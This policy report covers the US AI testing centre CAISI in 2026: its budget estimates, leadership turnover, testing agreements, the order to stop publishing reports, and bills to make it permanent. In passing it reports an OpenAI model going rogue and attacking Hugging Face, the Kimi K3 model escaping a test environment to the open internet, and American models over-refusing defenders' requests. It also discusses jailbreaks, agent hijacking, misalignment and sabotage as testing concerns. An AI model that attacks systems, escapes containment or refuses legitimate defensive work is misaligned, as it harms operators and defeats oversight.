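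The Senate was further behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The one covering NIST was still marked as a draft "in preparation for markup," when a committee amends and votes on a bill.

The government has been running on a stopgap law, which lets agencies keep spending at roughly the previous year's rate. Congress passed it on 1 September, and it lasts until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). With four days left, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that Senate leaders were preparing a large year-end package while House leaders preferred a separate funding bill. On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee released another stopgap, which included full-year money only for Congress itself and for military construction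 and veterans (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). If this second stopgap passes, the center will go into 2027 without the increase the President requested.

### What the assigned work would cost

IFP made the most detailed public estimate of what the center needs. It took the center's tasks from the Action Plan and Lutnick's June 2025 announcement, sorted them into four kinds of work, and estimated how many people each kind would need. It spoke with people at leading evaluation organizations and compared its numbers with the staffing of bodies such as UK AISI.

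IFP then estimated that each employee would cost about $351,000 a year. That is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. Dividing IFP's cost for each kind of work by this figure gives almost exact whole numbers, which shows how many people it had in mind.

| Work | Cost in the full version | People | What the smaller version would lose |
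|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 | Research with DARPA on interpretability and control; hackathons |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 | Everything beyond basic evaluations and baseline standards |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 | Frequent, comprehensive testing; most help to intelligence agencies |
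| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 | AI incident response in industry standards; active protection of companies' technology |

These 148 people cost $52 million. IFP then added one leadership or support employee for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for other overhead. To that subtotal it added 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing, for a total of "up to" $84 million a year for what it calls an equipped CAISI. The stated ratios give $74 million to $79 million. The gap is small for an estimate of this kind, and IFP's total seems to include somewhat more support staff than its description suggests.

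The smaller version, a "limited" CAISI, would cost $26 million. It could still run the core tests on new American and foreign models, which check for hacking ability, help with weapons, backdoors, and Chinese propaganda. If IFP's percentages also apply to this version, $26 million would pay for about 57 people, compared with about 33 for the current $15 million and about 184 for $84 million.

These totals depend mostly on the number of staff and the cost per person. If the center needed a third more staff, the full version would cost about $112 million. If computing cost three times as much as IFP assumed, the total would rise by only about $11 million. IFP used one pay rate for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior researchers.

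IFP's most doubtful assumption is that evaluations, once built, can run "for many years" before they need major updates, so it expects engineers to move from building tests to running them. But the center's experience suggests that tests become outdated sooner. On the Cybench hacking challenges, the best score the center published rose from 45% to 73.5% in about nine months. The center also changed the tests used in its China comparison within 11 weeks in 2026. If it has to keep replacing tests, it will permanently need engineers to build new ones.

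Some other assumptions keep the estimate low. IFP expected the Energy and Homeland Security departments to share the work on weapons tests. It assigned few people to general capability tests because companies already do them well. It also kept the teams working on backdoors and attacks small because outside researchers could do much of that work.

The model also reflects the gaps in the center's mandate. IFP priced the tasks the center had been given, so loss of control has no budget of its own. The nearest item is the research with DARPA, which is part of the smallest of the four kinds of work. The limited version, which is closest to the President's request, would drop that research entirely. It could keep up the tests of hacking and weapons, but it would do little to fill the gap in testing whether AI agents escape their operators' control.

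### Obernolte's $100 million and Kratsios's answer

Obernolte has suggested an even higher figure. His bill to make the center permanent would authorize $20 million a year, but when the House Science Committee considered it in June, he offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee put off changes to the funding level.

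Obernolte raised the subject again on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, testified before the committee about the 2027 budget. He told Kratsios the center would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". That would pay for about 220 people at IFP's cost per person.

Kratsios agreed only in part. "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," he said. He added that the government struggled to hire testers who could earn far more in private companies, and that he wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty," meaning a few years of government service. He named no figure in FedScoop's report, and the President had already asked for $27 million, so Kratsios's answer doesn't commit the White House to anything near Obernolte's number.

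Obernolte, a Republican, based his request for money partly on an incident OpenAI had disclosed that week, in which one of its models went rogue and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. He called this a "loss of control" and said it underscored the urgency of the center's mission. Loss of control was the one risk on Biden's list that Lutnick's list had dropped.

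### How much bigger is UK AISI?

Advocates often compare the center with its British counterpart, UK AISI. In a February 2026 statement supporting the Senate bill, the software trade association SIIA said UK AISI had "10x more staff and 10x more funding" (Office of Senator Young, *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026). IFP wrote that the $84 million budget it proposed for the center would be "on par with peer organizations," which suggests a smaller gap.

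The ratio of British to American funding depends on which American figure is used. If IFP's comparison means that UK AISI spends about $84 million a year, that is 8.4 times the center's $10 million appropriation, but only 5.6 times its $15 million budget, which includes money from the Technology Modernization Fund. UK AISI would need $100 million a year to reach ten times the appropriation, or $150 million to reach ten times the full budget.

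Exchange rates matter less. A British budget of £65 million, for example, is worth $81 million at $1.25 to the pound and $88 million at $1.35, which moves the ratio from 8.1 to 8.8. The choice of year could matter more, since $84 million would be only about three times the $27 million the President requested for 2027.

SIIA's claim about staff is harder to reconcile with these figures. At IFP's rate of $456,000 per person, which includes computing, contracts and overhead, the center's $15 million would pay for about 33 people. Ten times as many would mean a British staff of about 330, each costing about $255,000 on a budget of $84 million. That is possible if British salaries are much lower, but using "10x" for both staff and money looks more like a slogan than a calculation. The center also gets help from specialists in other agencies, whose salaries don't appear in its budget.

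IFP also claimed that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. This figure is a poor guide to what the center needs, because building a test of whether a model can attack a company network costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, and both institutes are testing many of the same models. The comparison does show that the United States could easily afford to spend more.

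### From safety to competition with China

In 2024, advocates argued for funding the institute on grounds of both safety and competition. Stevens wrote in July that funding it was critical "to remain competitive, while keeping Americans safe," and more than 60 organizations warned in their October letter that other countries would write the rules. Advocates could therefore use the same arguments with the Trump administration, and mostly had to change how much they emphasized each one.

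On 21 April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations wrote to the four House members who lead the work on NIST's funding, asking them to increase the money for NIST and the center (ARI 2026). They did not suggest an amount. They argued that the funding would support "American innovation and competitiveness through the AI Action Plan and other Administration priorities." The letter mentions potential risks and "safeguarding the public from harm," but the word "safety" appears only in the name of one signatory.

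ARI had used similar language in January, when its president, Brad Carson, said of the House appropriations bill that lawmakers of both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI" (MacKenzie, *House passes approps bill boosting funding for NIST, NAIRR, BIS*). The center's own share of the bill had not grown, so he was celebrating the funding for NIST as a whole.

IFP relied more on security arguments. It opened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that had made AI much better at carrying out cyberattacks on its own. It wrote that the government was largely unprepared. The White House hastily assembled a task force, and weeks after Mythos came out, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still didn't have access to the model. IFP called its goal "American AI readiness" and compared the $84 million with the price of one F-35 fighter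 jet.

This approach makes sense with an administration that dislikes regulation, because advocates could ask for money to carry out the President's Action Plan instead of defending an office Biden created. But arguments based on the plan support the tasks in it and give appropriators little reason to fund exploratory work on risks it mentions only briefly. Advocates who privately care most about catastrophic risks may win a larger office that spends much of its time on Chinese models and export promotion.

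The signatories have interests of their own. Workday, which sells business software, and Trustible, which sells AI governance tools, could benefit from federal standards their customers trust, as could SIIA's members. Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley and research groups such as FAR.AI could compete for contracts and grants, which would get about $7 million a year under IFP's full budget. IFP also signed the letter, so its cost model comes from an organization campaigning for the money. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, but it is a reason to check their assumptions.

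The large AI developers signed the 2024 letter but not this one. They may have supported more funding in other ways, but a letter without them is less persuasive to appropriators who want to know whether industry values the tests.

### How fast could a small office grow?

On IFP's assumptions, increasing the center's funding from $15 million to $84 million would mean hiring about 150 people into an office that could afford about 33. Recruiting, which Kratsios raised, is a serious obstacle because the center would be looking for the same researchers as the companies it tests. IFP suggests special federal pay authorities for senior staff, but those would raise the cost per person, already one of the two main factors in IFP's total.

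Money also arrives late. The fiscal 2026 law came almost four months into the fiscal year, and under NIST's budget timeline the executive branch then reviews the agency's spending plan. A center that received $84 million on that schedule would have little more than half a year to spend its first installment, and would be tempted to use it on contractors. Outside firms can build benchmarks, but they can't easily replace government staff who have security clearances and access to unreleased models.

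Another argument against expanding the center, apart from hiring, is that much of the expertise it needs on weapons already exists at the national laboratories and intelligence agencies, and companies already run general capability tests. Congress might get more from paying the laboratories and agencies to help the center than from building the same teams at NIST. House appropriators are also holding funding for NIST's laboratories below last year's level, so each extra dollar for the center could come out of another program's budget.

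These objections are much stronger against an immediate jump to $84 million or $100 million than against the President's request. The 34 positions he asked for, at about $472,000 each, would roughly double the staff that the current budget supports. That price is close to IFP's cost per person. The growth would be fast for a government office, but manageable. Waiting also has drawbacks, because the center can't recruit for new positions until Congress funds them, and the models it is supposed to test keep improving in the meantime.

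If Congress does not act, the administration has other ways to find money. IFP points to NIST's main research account, which it estimates at about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. Gates and Szakal's figures suggest less money is available, because only $844 million of the 2026 account went to laboratory programs and the rest went to projects chosen by Congress. Covering the $69 million gap between the center's current budget and IFP's full version would take about 8% of the laboratories' money. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could buy tests from the center or lend it staff. IFP considered these purchases and staff loans too piecemeal to support even its limited version.

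Congress could also pass the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit foundation to support NIST with money from industry and philanthropy. IFP would have the foundation fund fellowships and partnerships, while Congress would still fund the center's core work. This limit matters because the center would have the same conflict of interest as a private auditor if AI developers paid for its testing, even through a foundation.

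## Agreements, dismissals and the halt to public reports, April to July 2026

CAISI had two directors between April and July 2026, one for four days and the next for about three months. During that time the center signed agreements to test three more companies' models, and then White House officials told it to stop publishing its reports on models.

### Burns and Fall

The Commerce Department's first choice as director was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He started on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post report. Officials worried about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration.

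The department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Commerce chose Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, and that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The two accounts differ mainly over who made the decision and why. The Post's account is more convincing because departments don't often replace a director in his first week over an ordinary change of plan.

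If this is right, the center's recruiting problem will get worse, because most people who have worked on frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Christiano, for example, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. An Anthropic researcher considering one of Kratsios's "tours of duty" now has a good reason to stay at the company.

Fall had a more conventional background. He had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

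### The May agreements

On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which makes the Grok models. It would test the companies' models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identified these as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The center now had agreements with five developers, but not with Meta.

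The announcement gave more detail about how the testing works than the one in 2024. Developers often give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

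NIST also disclosed that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of advanced models that were still unreleased. The center had published only a small fraction of that number. NIST didn't define an evaluation, so the total could be all large studies or a few large studies and many quick checks.

Like the 2024 announcement, this one did not mention a minimum period of access or a right to delay a release under the contracts. It also gave no deadline for handing over a model. NIST expected the testing to lead to "voluntary product improvements," which means the company decides whether to make changes.

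The center took the page down within a week, on a Friday, apparently 8 May, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Lawfare cited the Washington Post's report of "sensitivity" at the White House. By the following Monday the old link led to an error message, and it later redirected to the center's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

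The most likely explanation is a dispute inside the administration. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported that month in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that officials were sharply split over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. Commerce had just publicized that its own testers had agreements with three more leading developers and could work in classified settings. People who wanted the intelligence agencies to lead may have disliked that, but this is an inference from the timing.

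Removing the page doesn't seem to have ended the agreements. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two sources who said the center was still testing frontier models as it always had. There is better evidence that the older agreements were still in effect than that the new ones were. The center's July report on GLM-5.2 drew on special access to OpenAI and Anthropic models, but its table of scores includes no model from Google, Microsoft or xAI.

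### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. The order directed the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but not CAISI, to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

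A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out the President's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort," but her statement did not confirm or explain the pause. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* gives a full summary of the Journal's story.

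The Journal described the instruction as a "pause" tied to a particular task, but later accounts made it sound more final. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote on 26 June of reports that CAISI had to "cease" publishing its findings, and Transformer wrote that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing. The Journal's sources were unnamed, so the exact wording is uncertain, as is whether the instruction covered Chinese models as well as American ones.

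Some officials objected that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They also had reason to worry about capacity. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's story.

### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

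That same week Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. A closely related model, Claude Mythos 5, was available only to a small number of users. On 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend exports of both models and keep foreign nationals from using them. He feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models and that the models could be used for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which cited Reuters.

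Five Democratic senators described what happened next in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide within hours. After private negotiations, Commerce let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it lifted the controls completely on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

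*Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a PBS report by Sy and Hudgins, called the action against Anthropic unprecedented. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both criticized it, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the administration had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose," according to Gizmodo.

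Lutnick signed the letter, and his department had the legal power. But Transformer described the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the President: former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico's list of officials who took part in the discussions, which Transformer repeated, also includes Cairncross, Commerce's export control chief Jeffrey Kessler and three White House aides, but not Fall. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

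Bessent's role shows how informal the process was. He doesn't directly oversee AI testing, but he was the contact when Amazon raised concerns about safety at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

CAISI had some part in the Anthropic case. It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The timing fits that conclusion, since Commerce acted on Friday, before the technical meetings. The center's findings may have mattered more in the negotiations that followed, but no public evidence shows this.

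Even less is known about testing of GPT-5.6. Transformer described the center as only peripherally involved in the administration's decision to delay and then approve the model, and did not mention any test of it.

The senators wrote that the administration's undisclosed security concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding." It was odd to give CAISI's testers only a minor role in this case, because CAISI knows how to measure jailbreaks. A jailbreak might get a model to answer one kind of question that a search engine would answer anyway, or it might let anyone who copies the prompt use the model for skilled hacking. Testers can tell these apart by trying the same jailbreak on many requests and on rival companies' models. If the rival models are just as easy to jailbreak and just as capable, banning one company's model does little good.

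The five senators asked the administration for rules along these lines. They asked how it would distinguish among isolated jailbreaks, fixable weaknesses and capabilities that create unacceptable risk, and how it would treat developers with comparable models consistently. They also asked which agencies evaluate models and which make the decisions, naming CAISI among the possibilities. CAISI, which couldn't compel anyone, was in the same Commerce Department as the export authority that could shut down a model overnight, and the senators could not tell how one was supposed to inform the other.

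### Credit in the companies' system cards

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. CAISI has published no full report of its own on an American model since 2024, so these cards are one of the few places where the public might learn what it found.

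Several factors could explain why the comparison looks bad for CAISI. A company chooses what to print in its card and can't print classified findings. The two institutes also share research and testing under a memorandum of understanding, so a company may credit only one of them for work both did. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, by Transformer's count, so it should find more.

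OpenAI had publicly credited CAISI with finding two vulnerabilities in its agents in 2025, so secrecy can't explain everything. If CAISI had found similar flaws in GPT-5.6, OpenAI would have had little reason to hide its help. The cards are therefore reasonable evidence that the British contributed more to fixing these models, but much weaker evidence about the skill of CAISI's testers, who may have had less time with the models or different questions to answer.

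### Fall's resignation

Fall resigned on Monday 20 July. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) but gave no public reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director of the center while continuing to run NIST.

PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) relayed news reports that Fall's position had always been temporary. NIST, however, had called him "Director," with no "acting," in May. The article also relayed a report that the White House had not named CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. CAISI would have been an obvious participant because it had spent months measuring how well models exploit such vulnerabilities. Neither report establishes why Fall left.

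Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, went further in his August letter to Lutnick, citing public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026). The evidence for this is good for Burns but thin for Fall, whom the Transformer article that Khanna cited still describes as the center's leader.

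In July the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. There still wasn't one in early November, when Raman had been acting director for longer than Fall had been director.

### What stopped and what resumed

The Associated Press reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 8 November 2026). NIST's dated publications show that this claim is too broad.

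| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| 5 May | Announcement of three agreements, later removed | American companies |
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model, with American scores for comparison |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Chinese model, with American scores for comparison |
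| August or later | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| October | Guidance on incidents involving agents | Advice to developers |
| 24 November | Draft guide to measuring uplift | Testing methods |

CAISI published no model assessments for 11 weeks, from 1 May to 17 July, and half of that gap came before the Journal's story. CAISI's mandate sets no publishing schedule, so the gap wouldn't prove much without the Journal's reporting. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, but NIST released it on 17 July, and it gives Z.ai's market value as of that day. Somebody was evidently still working on it after the cover date. Officials may have been reviewing it, though government documents often take that long anyway.

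By mid-July, the center could publish detailed results on Chinese models, so the pause had either never applied to them or had ended for them. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks after Budd asked for publication to continue, but the dates alone don't show that his letter led to its release.

CAISI published no reports on American models after the order, but it hadn't published a full one before it either. The order may have prevented a first report on something like Mythos, when the public had most reason to want one. Farther down in its story, the Associated Press described the halt more narrowly and more defensibly, as affecting reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing.

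Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which it had measured for DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. He was right about the GLM-5.2 assessment, which covers general abilities, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards but has no section on political narratives. The Kimi K3 assessment dealt only with hacking. The Action Plan had told CAISI to study Chinese models' political answers but to publish the results only "as appropriate," so leaving them out didn't necessarily break an instruction. Security would still be a strange reason to withhold them, since anyone can ask a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square.

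### The arguments over secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for American models that nobody outside the company and the government can use. If the government reported publicly that an unreleased model can build working attacks on a web browser, foreign intelligence services would learn which company to steal from. Details of a successful jailbreak help attackers until the developer fixes it. Published test questions can end up in models' training data. Cooperation is also voluntary, so a company that expected every embarrassing result to appear on a government website might hand over less.

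These are good reasons to withhold details and delay some reports, but they don't justify stopping all reports. The Kimi K3 assessment included success rates on attacks but no working attack. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which presumably has similar worries, but still published its own hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July.

Keeping test results secret protects very little when a model is open-weight, because attackers can download the model and test it themselves, while businesses deciding whether to use it are left without the information. Senator Budd's office made this argument about DeepSeek, whose security weaknesses CAISI had publicized so that developers and companies could avoid them. Kimi K3 is another example. According to Khanna, the model escaped a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. The July assessment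 had described its weak safeguards, which gave readers a reason to contain it more carefully.

Budd, a member of the President's party, also argued that published findings help outside researchers and testing organizations, which build on the center's methods. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. His request was modest, since he asked for publication only "to the extent possible," which leaves plenty of room for classified work.

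The Democratic senators were more concerned with how secrecy affects customers' decisions. They argued that customers who can't predict when the government will cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one that they can run themselves. As evidence, they noted in a letter from Senator Schiff's office that the share price of a Chinese lab under American trade restrictions roughly doubled after the 12 June order. This evidence is weak because the order may not have been the only cause. The senators didn't name the lab, but if they meant Z.ai, which trades in Hong Kong, the company released GLM-5.2 only four days after the order, and a strong new model would also have raised its share price.

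The senators' other example is better. After the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. The senators worried that American developers were overcorrecting in response to an opaque process. Published tests would help, because developers could use them to learn which refusals reduce risk and which only hinder defenders.

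Public reports would also let outsiders check the government's reasoning. In June the administration shut off two models worldwide over a danger it hadn't disclosed, and lifted the controls 18 days later. Anthropic may have fixed a real danger, or the danger may have been minor from the start. CAISI had apparently tested the model and might have been able to settle the question, but there is no public report.

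In their letter of 3 August, the senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days of receipt, with a classified annex if necessary. Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the dismissals, the removed web page and the blocked reports. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

The 2024 tests already offered a workable compromise. Developers got the findings before release, and the public got them within weeks afterwards. The center could do the same for much stronger models without telling attackers how to misuse them if it waited longer to publish serious weaknesses and gave other agencies a classified version.

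## The 2026 bills to make the center permanent

By mid-June 2026 the White House had pushed out one director of the center and told the center to stop publishing its reports on models. No law about the center prevented either step. Members of Congress offered four proposals that year to write the center into law. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, whose 2024 bill had expired without a floor vote, was involved in three of them.

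| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | American Leadership in AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Obernolte, Foushee | Obernolte, Trahan | Young, Cantwell | Lieu |
| Date | Introduced 18 June | Draft released 4 June | Introduced 26 February | Text dated 21 April |
| Name of the office | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
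| Money for the center | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | No sum listed | $10 million, 2027 only |
| New duties for large developers | None | Risk plans and incident reports | None | None on testing |
| State AI laws | Left alone | Blocks rules on model development for three years | Left alone | Left alone |

Only the first got through a committee, so its wording matters most.

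### The AI Security and Innovation Act, clause by clause

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, with one Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House Science Committee. The House draft dates from 16 June. Six days later Obernolte had a full replacement text ready, which the committee published as *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The committee added three amendments to the replacement on 25 June and then approved it.

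| | Draft of 16 June | Text the committee approved |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Covered frontier systems," which the center defines | "Covered artificial intelligence systems," which the center defines together with other agencies |
| Who can sign a voluntary agreement | Any capable developer or evaluator | The same, except those located in a foreign adversary |
| Risks named for those agreements | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Adds AI systems that do AI research on their own |
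| Standards and guidelines | The center must publish them, after consulting AI developers | No duty to publish; the center must try to consult companies, academics and nonprofits |
| Review of the center's publications | No clause | NIST's usual internal review, where practicable |
| AI agents | No clause | Standards for testing systems that take "self-directed actions" |

The bill would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the center within NIST. It lists what the center and its director "shall" do, whereas Obernolte's 2024 bill used "may." An administration that kept the office open but stopped its testing would therefore be breaking the law, although nobody outside the government could easily enforce the requirement.

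**Duties.** The director would evaluate and improve security measures and try to reduce the risk of misuse. The bill names seven threats, including jailbreaks, model theft, tampering, and prompt injection (the technique behind agent hijacking). The director would also evaluate systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, track how they compare, and help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards. These duties don't specifically cover systems from other countries, such as France or Canada, but the director could test "any relevant" system.

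**Voluntary agreements.** The center would set up a process for companies to volunteer their systems for classified or unclassified evaluation. This would expand its role, since Lutnick's 2025 list had it lead only unclassified evaluations. But the bill doesn't require any agreements, and neither version mentions testing models before release, which more than 60 companies and organizations had asked Congress for in October 2024.

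Much of the bill depends on a term it doesn't define. The June draft gave NIST 180 days to publish a definition of "covered frontier system" based on what a system can do. The committee's text drops "frontier" and covers systems "with national or economic security implications." That could be an improvement, since a small model trained for biology might be dangerous without being among the most capable models. But the center would no longer write the definition alone and would have to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Officials were already fighting over which agencies should evaluate models, and they could end up fighting over the definition too.

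The center's director would have to be included in "any interagency process" on AI policy that the President's executive office convenes. The director could also send assessments and recommendations straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This access would be unusual for such a small office, because an office inside NIST normally has to work through NIST's director and the Commerce Secretary.

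**Optional publication.** The director "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate." This permission applies to evaluations under the paragraph on American and adversary systems, but not to those under the separate paragraph on voluntary agreements. Most tests of unreleased American models happen under those agreements, so a cautious lawyer could tell the center that the permission doesn't cover those tests.

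**Confidentiality.** Anything a company gives the center would be exempt from public-records requests, and the center could publish it only with the company's consent. The bill leaves unclear whether this covers test scores, which the center produces using the company's model. A company that disliked its results could argue for keeping them secret.

**The bar on regulation.** No federal, state, local or tribal government could use information a company shares with the center to regulate the company's related activities. The 2024 House bill had a similar rule. Obernolte told a hearing in January 2026 that the center's evaluations were essential to building a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators," MeriTalk reported. The two positions are consistent only if the toolbox contains test methods rather than test results. A bank regulator could use the center's method to test a bank's chatbot,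 but couldn't act on what the chatbot's developer had told the center.

A separate clause denies the director any power to make or enforce rules.

The Secretary could hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. Recruiting is one of the center's worst problems, so the higher pay would help. But at the Institute for Progress's cost per person, $20 million would support about 44 people, and only a third of them could receive the higher pay.

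The bill authorizes $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 through 2032, more than the roughly $15 million a year the center has been operating on but $7 million less than the President requested for 2027. The whole section expires five years after enactment. If it became law in January 2027, the center would lose its legal basis in January 2032, about a quarter of the way through the last fiscal year of authorized funding.

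A few other clauses would reverse parts of the 2025 mandate. The center could share information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries. This would give its joint tests with UK AISI a basis in law. The Secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. The report would also cover capabilities that AI systems might "plausibly possess in the upcoming years," a much looser standard than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks." The bill doesn't give the center the job of resisting foreign regulation, although the Secretary could still assign it.

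The Secretary could also study whether to move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency. The study is optional, but it suggests that the sponsors weren't sure the center should stay in a measurement laboratory permanently.

### Misuse is in the text, but loss of control is not

All seven threats named in the bill are familiar computer-security problems, and the duty attached to them is to reduce "misuse." The term "loss of control" doesn't appear in the bill. Foushee's amendment, in the version that the House Science Committee's Democrats posted, would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and sabotage in this context usually means that a model secretly undermines the work people give it.

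Foushee withdrew the amendment. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, which records what happened to each proposal, describes it only as adding child safety assessments. Most of its text dealt with risks to minors, which may be why she withdrew it. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Republicans had blocked efforts on young people's exposure to AI, and that Democrats had risked losing whole bills if they pressed some of their proposals. Roll Call reported one such case, in which Representative Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centers if she offered her amendment. No public account explains why Foushee withdrew hers, so it isn't clear that anyone objected to the two items on misalignment and sabotage.

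The three amendments that the committee did adopt cover some of the same ground:

- George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" to the risks that the center can test under voluntary agreements. The wording in the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) limits this to what is "practicable and appropriate."
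- Bill Foster of Illinois, who had called the 2024 bill "just noise" without more money, added standards for testing AI agents. The text of Foster's amendment describes systems that act by themselves toward a goal the user has set.
- Foushee added testing that advances interpretability, according to the text of her second amendment.

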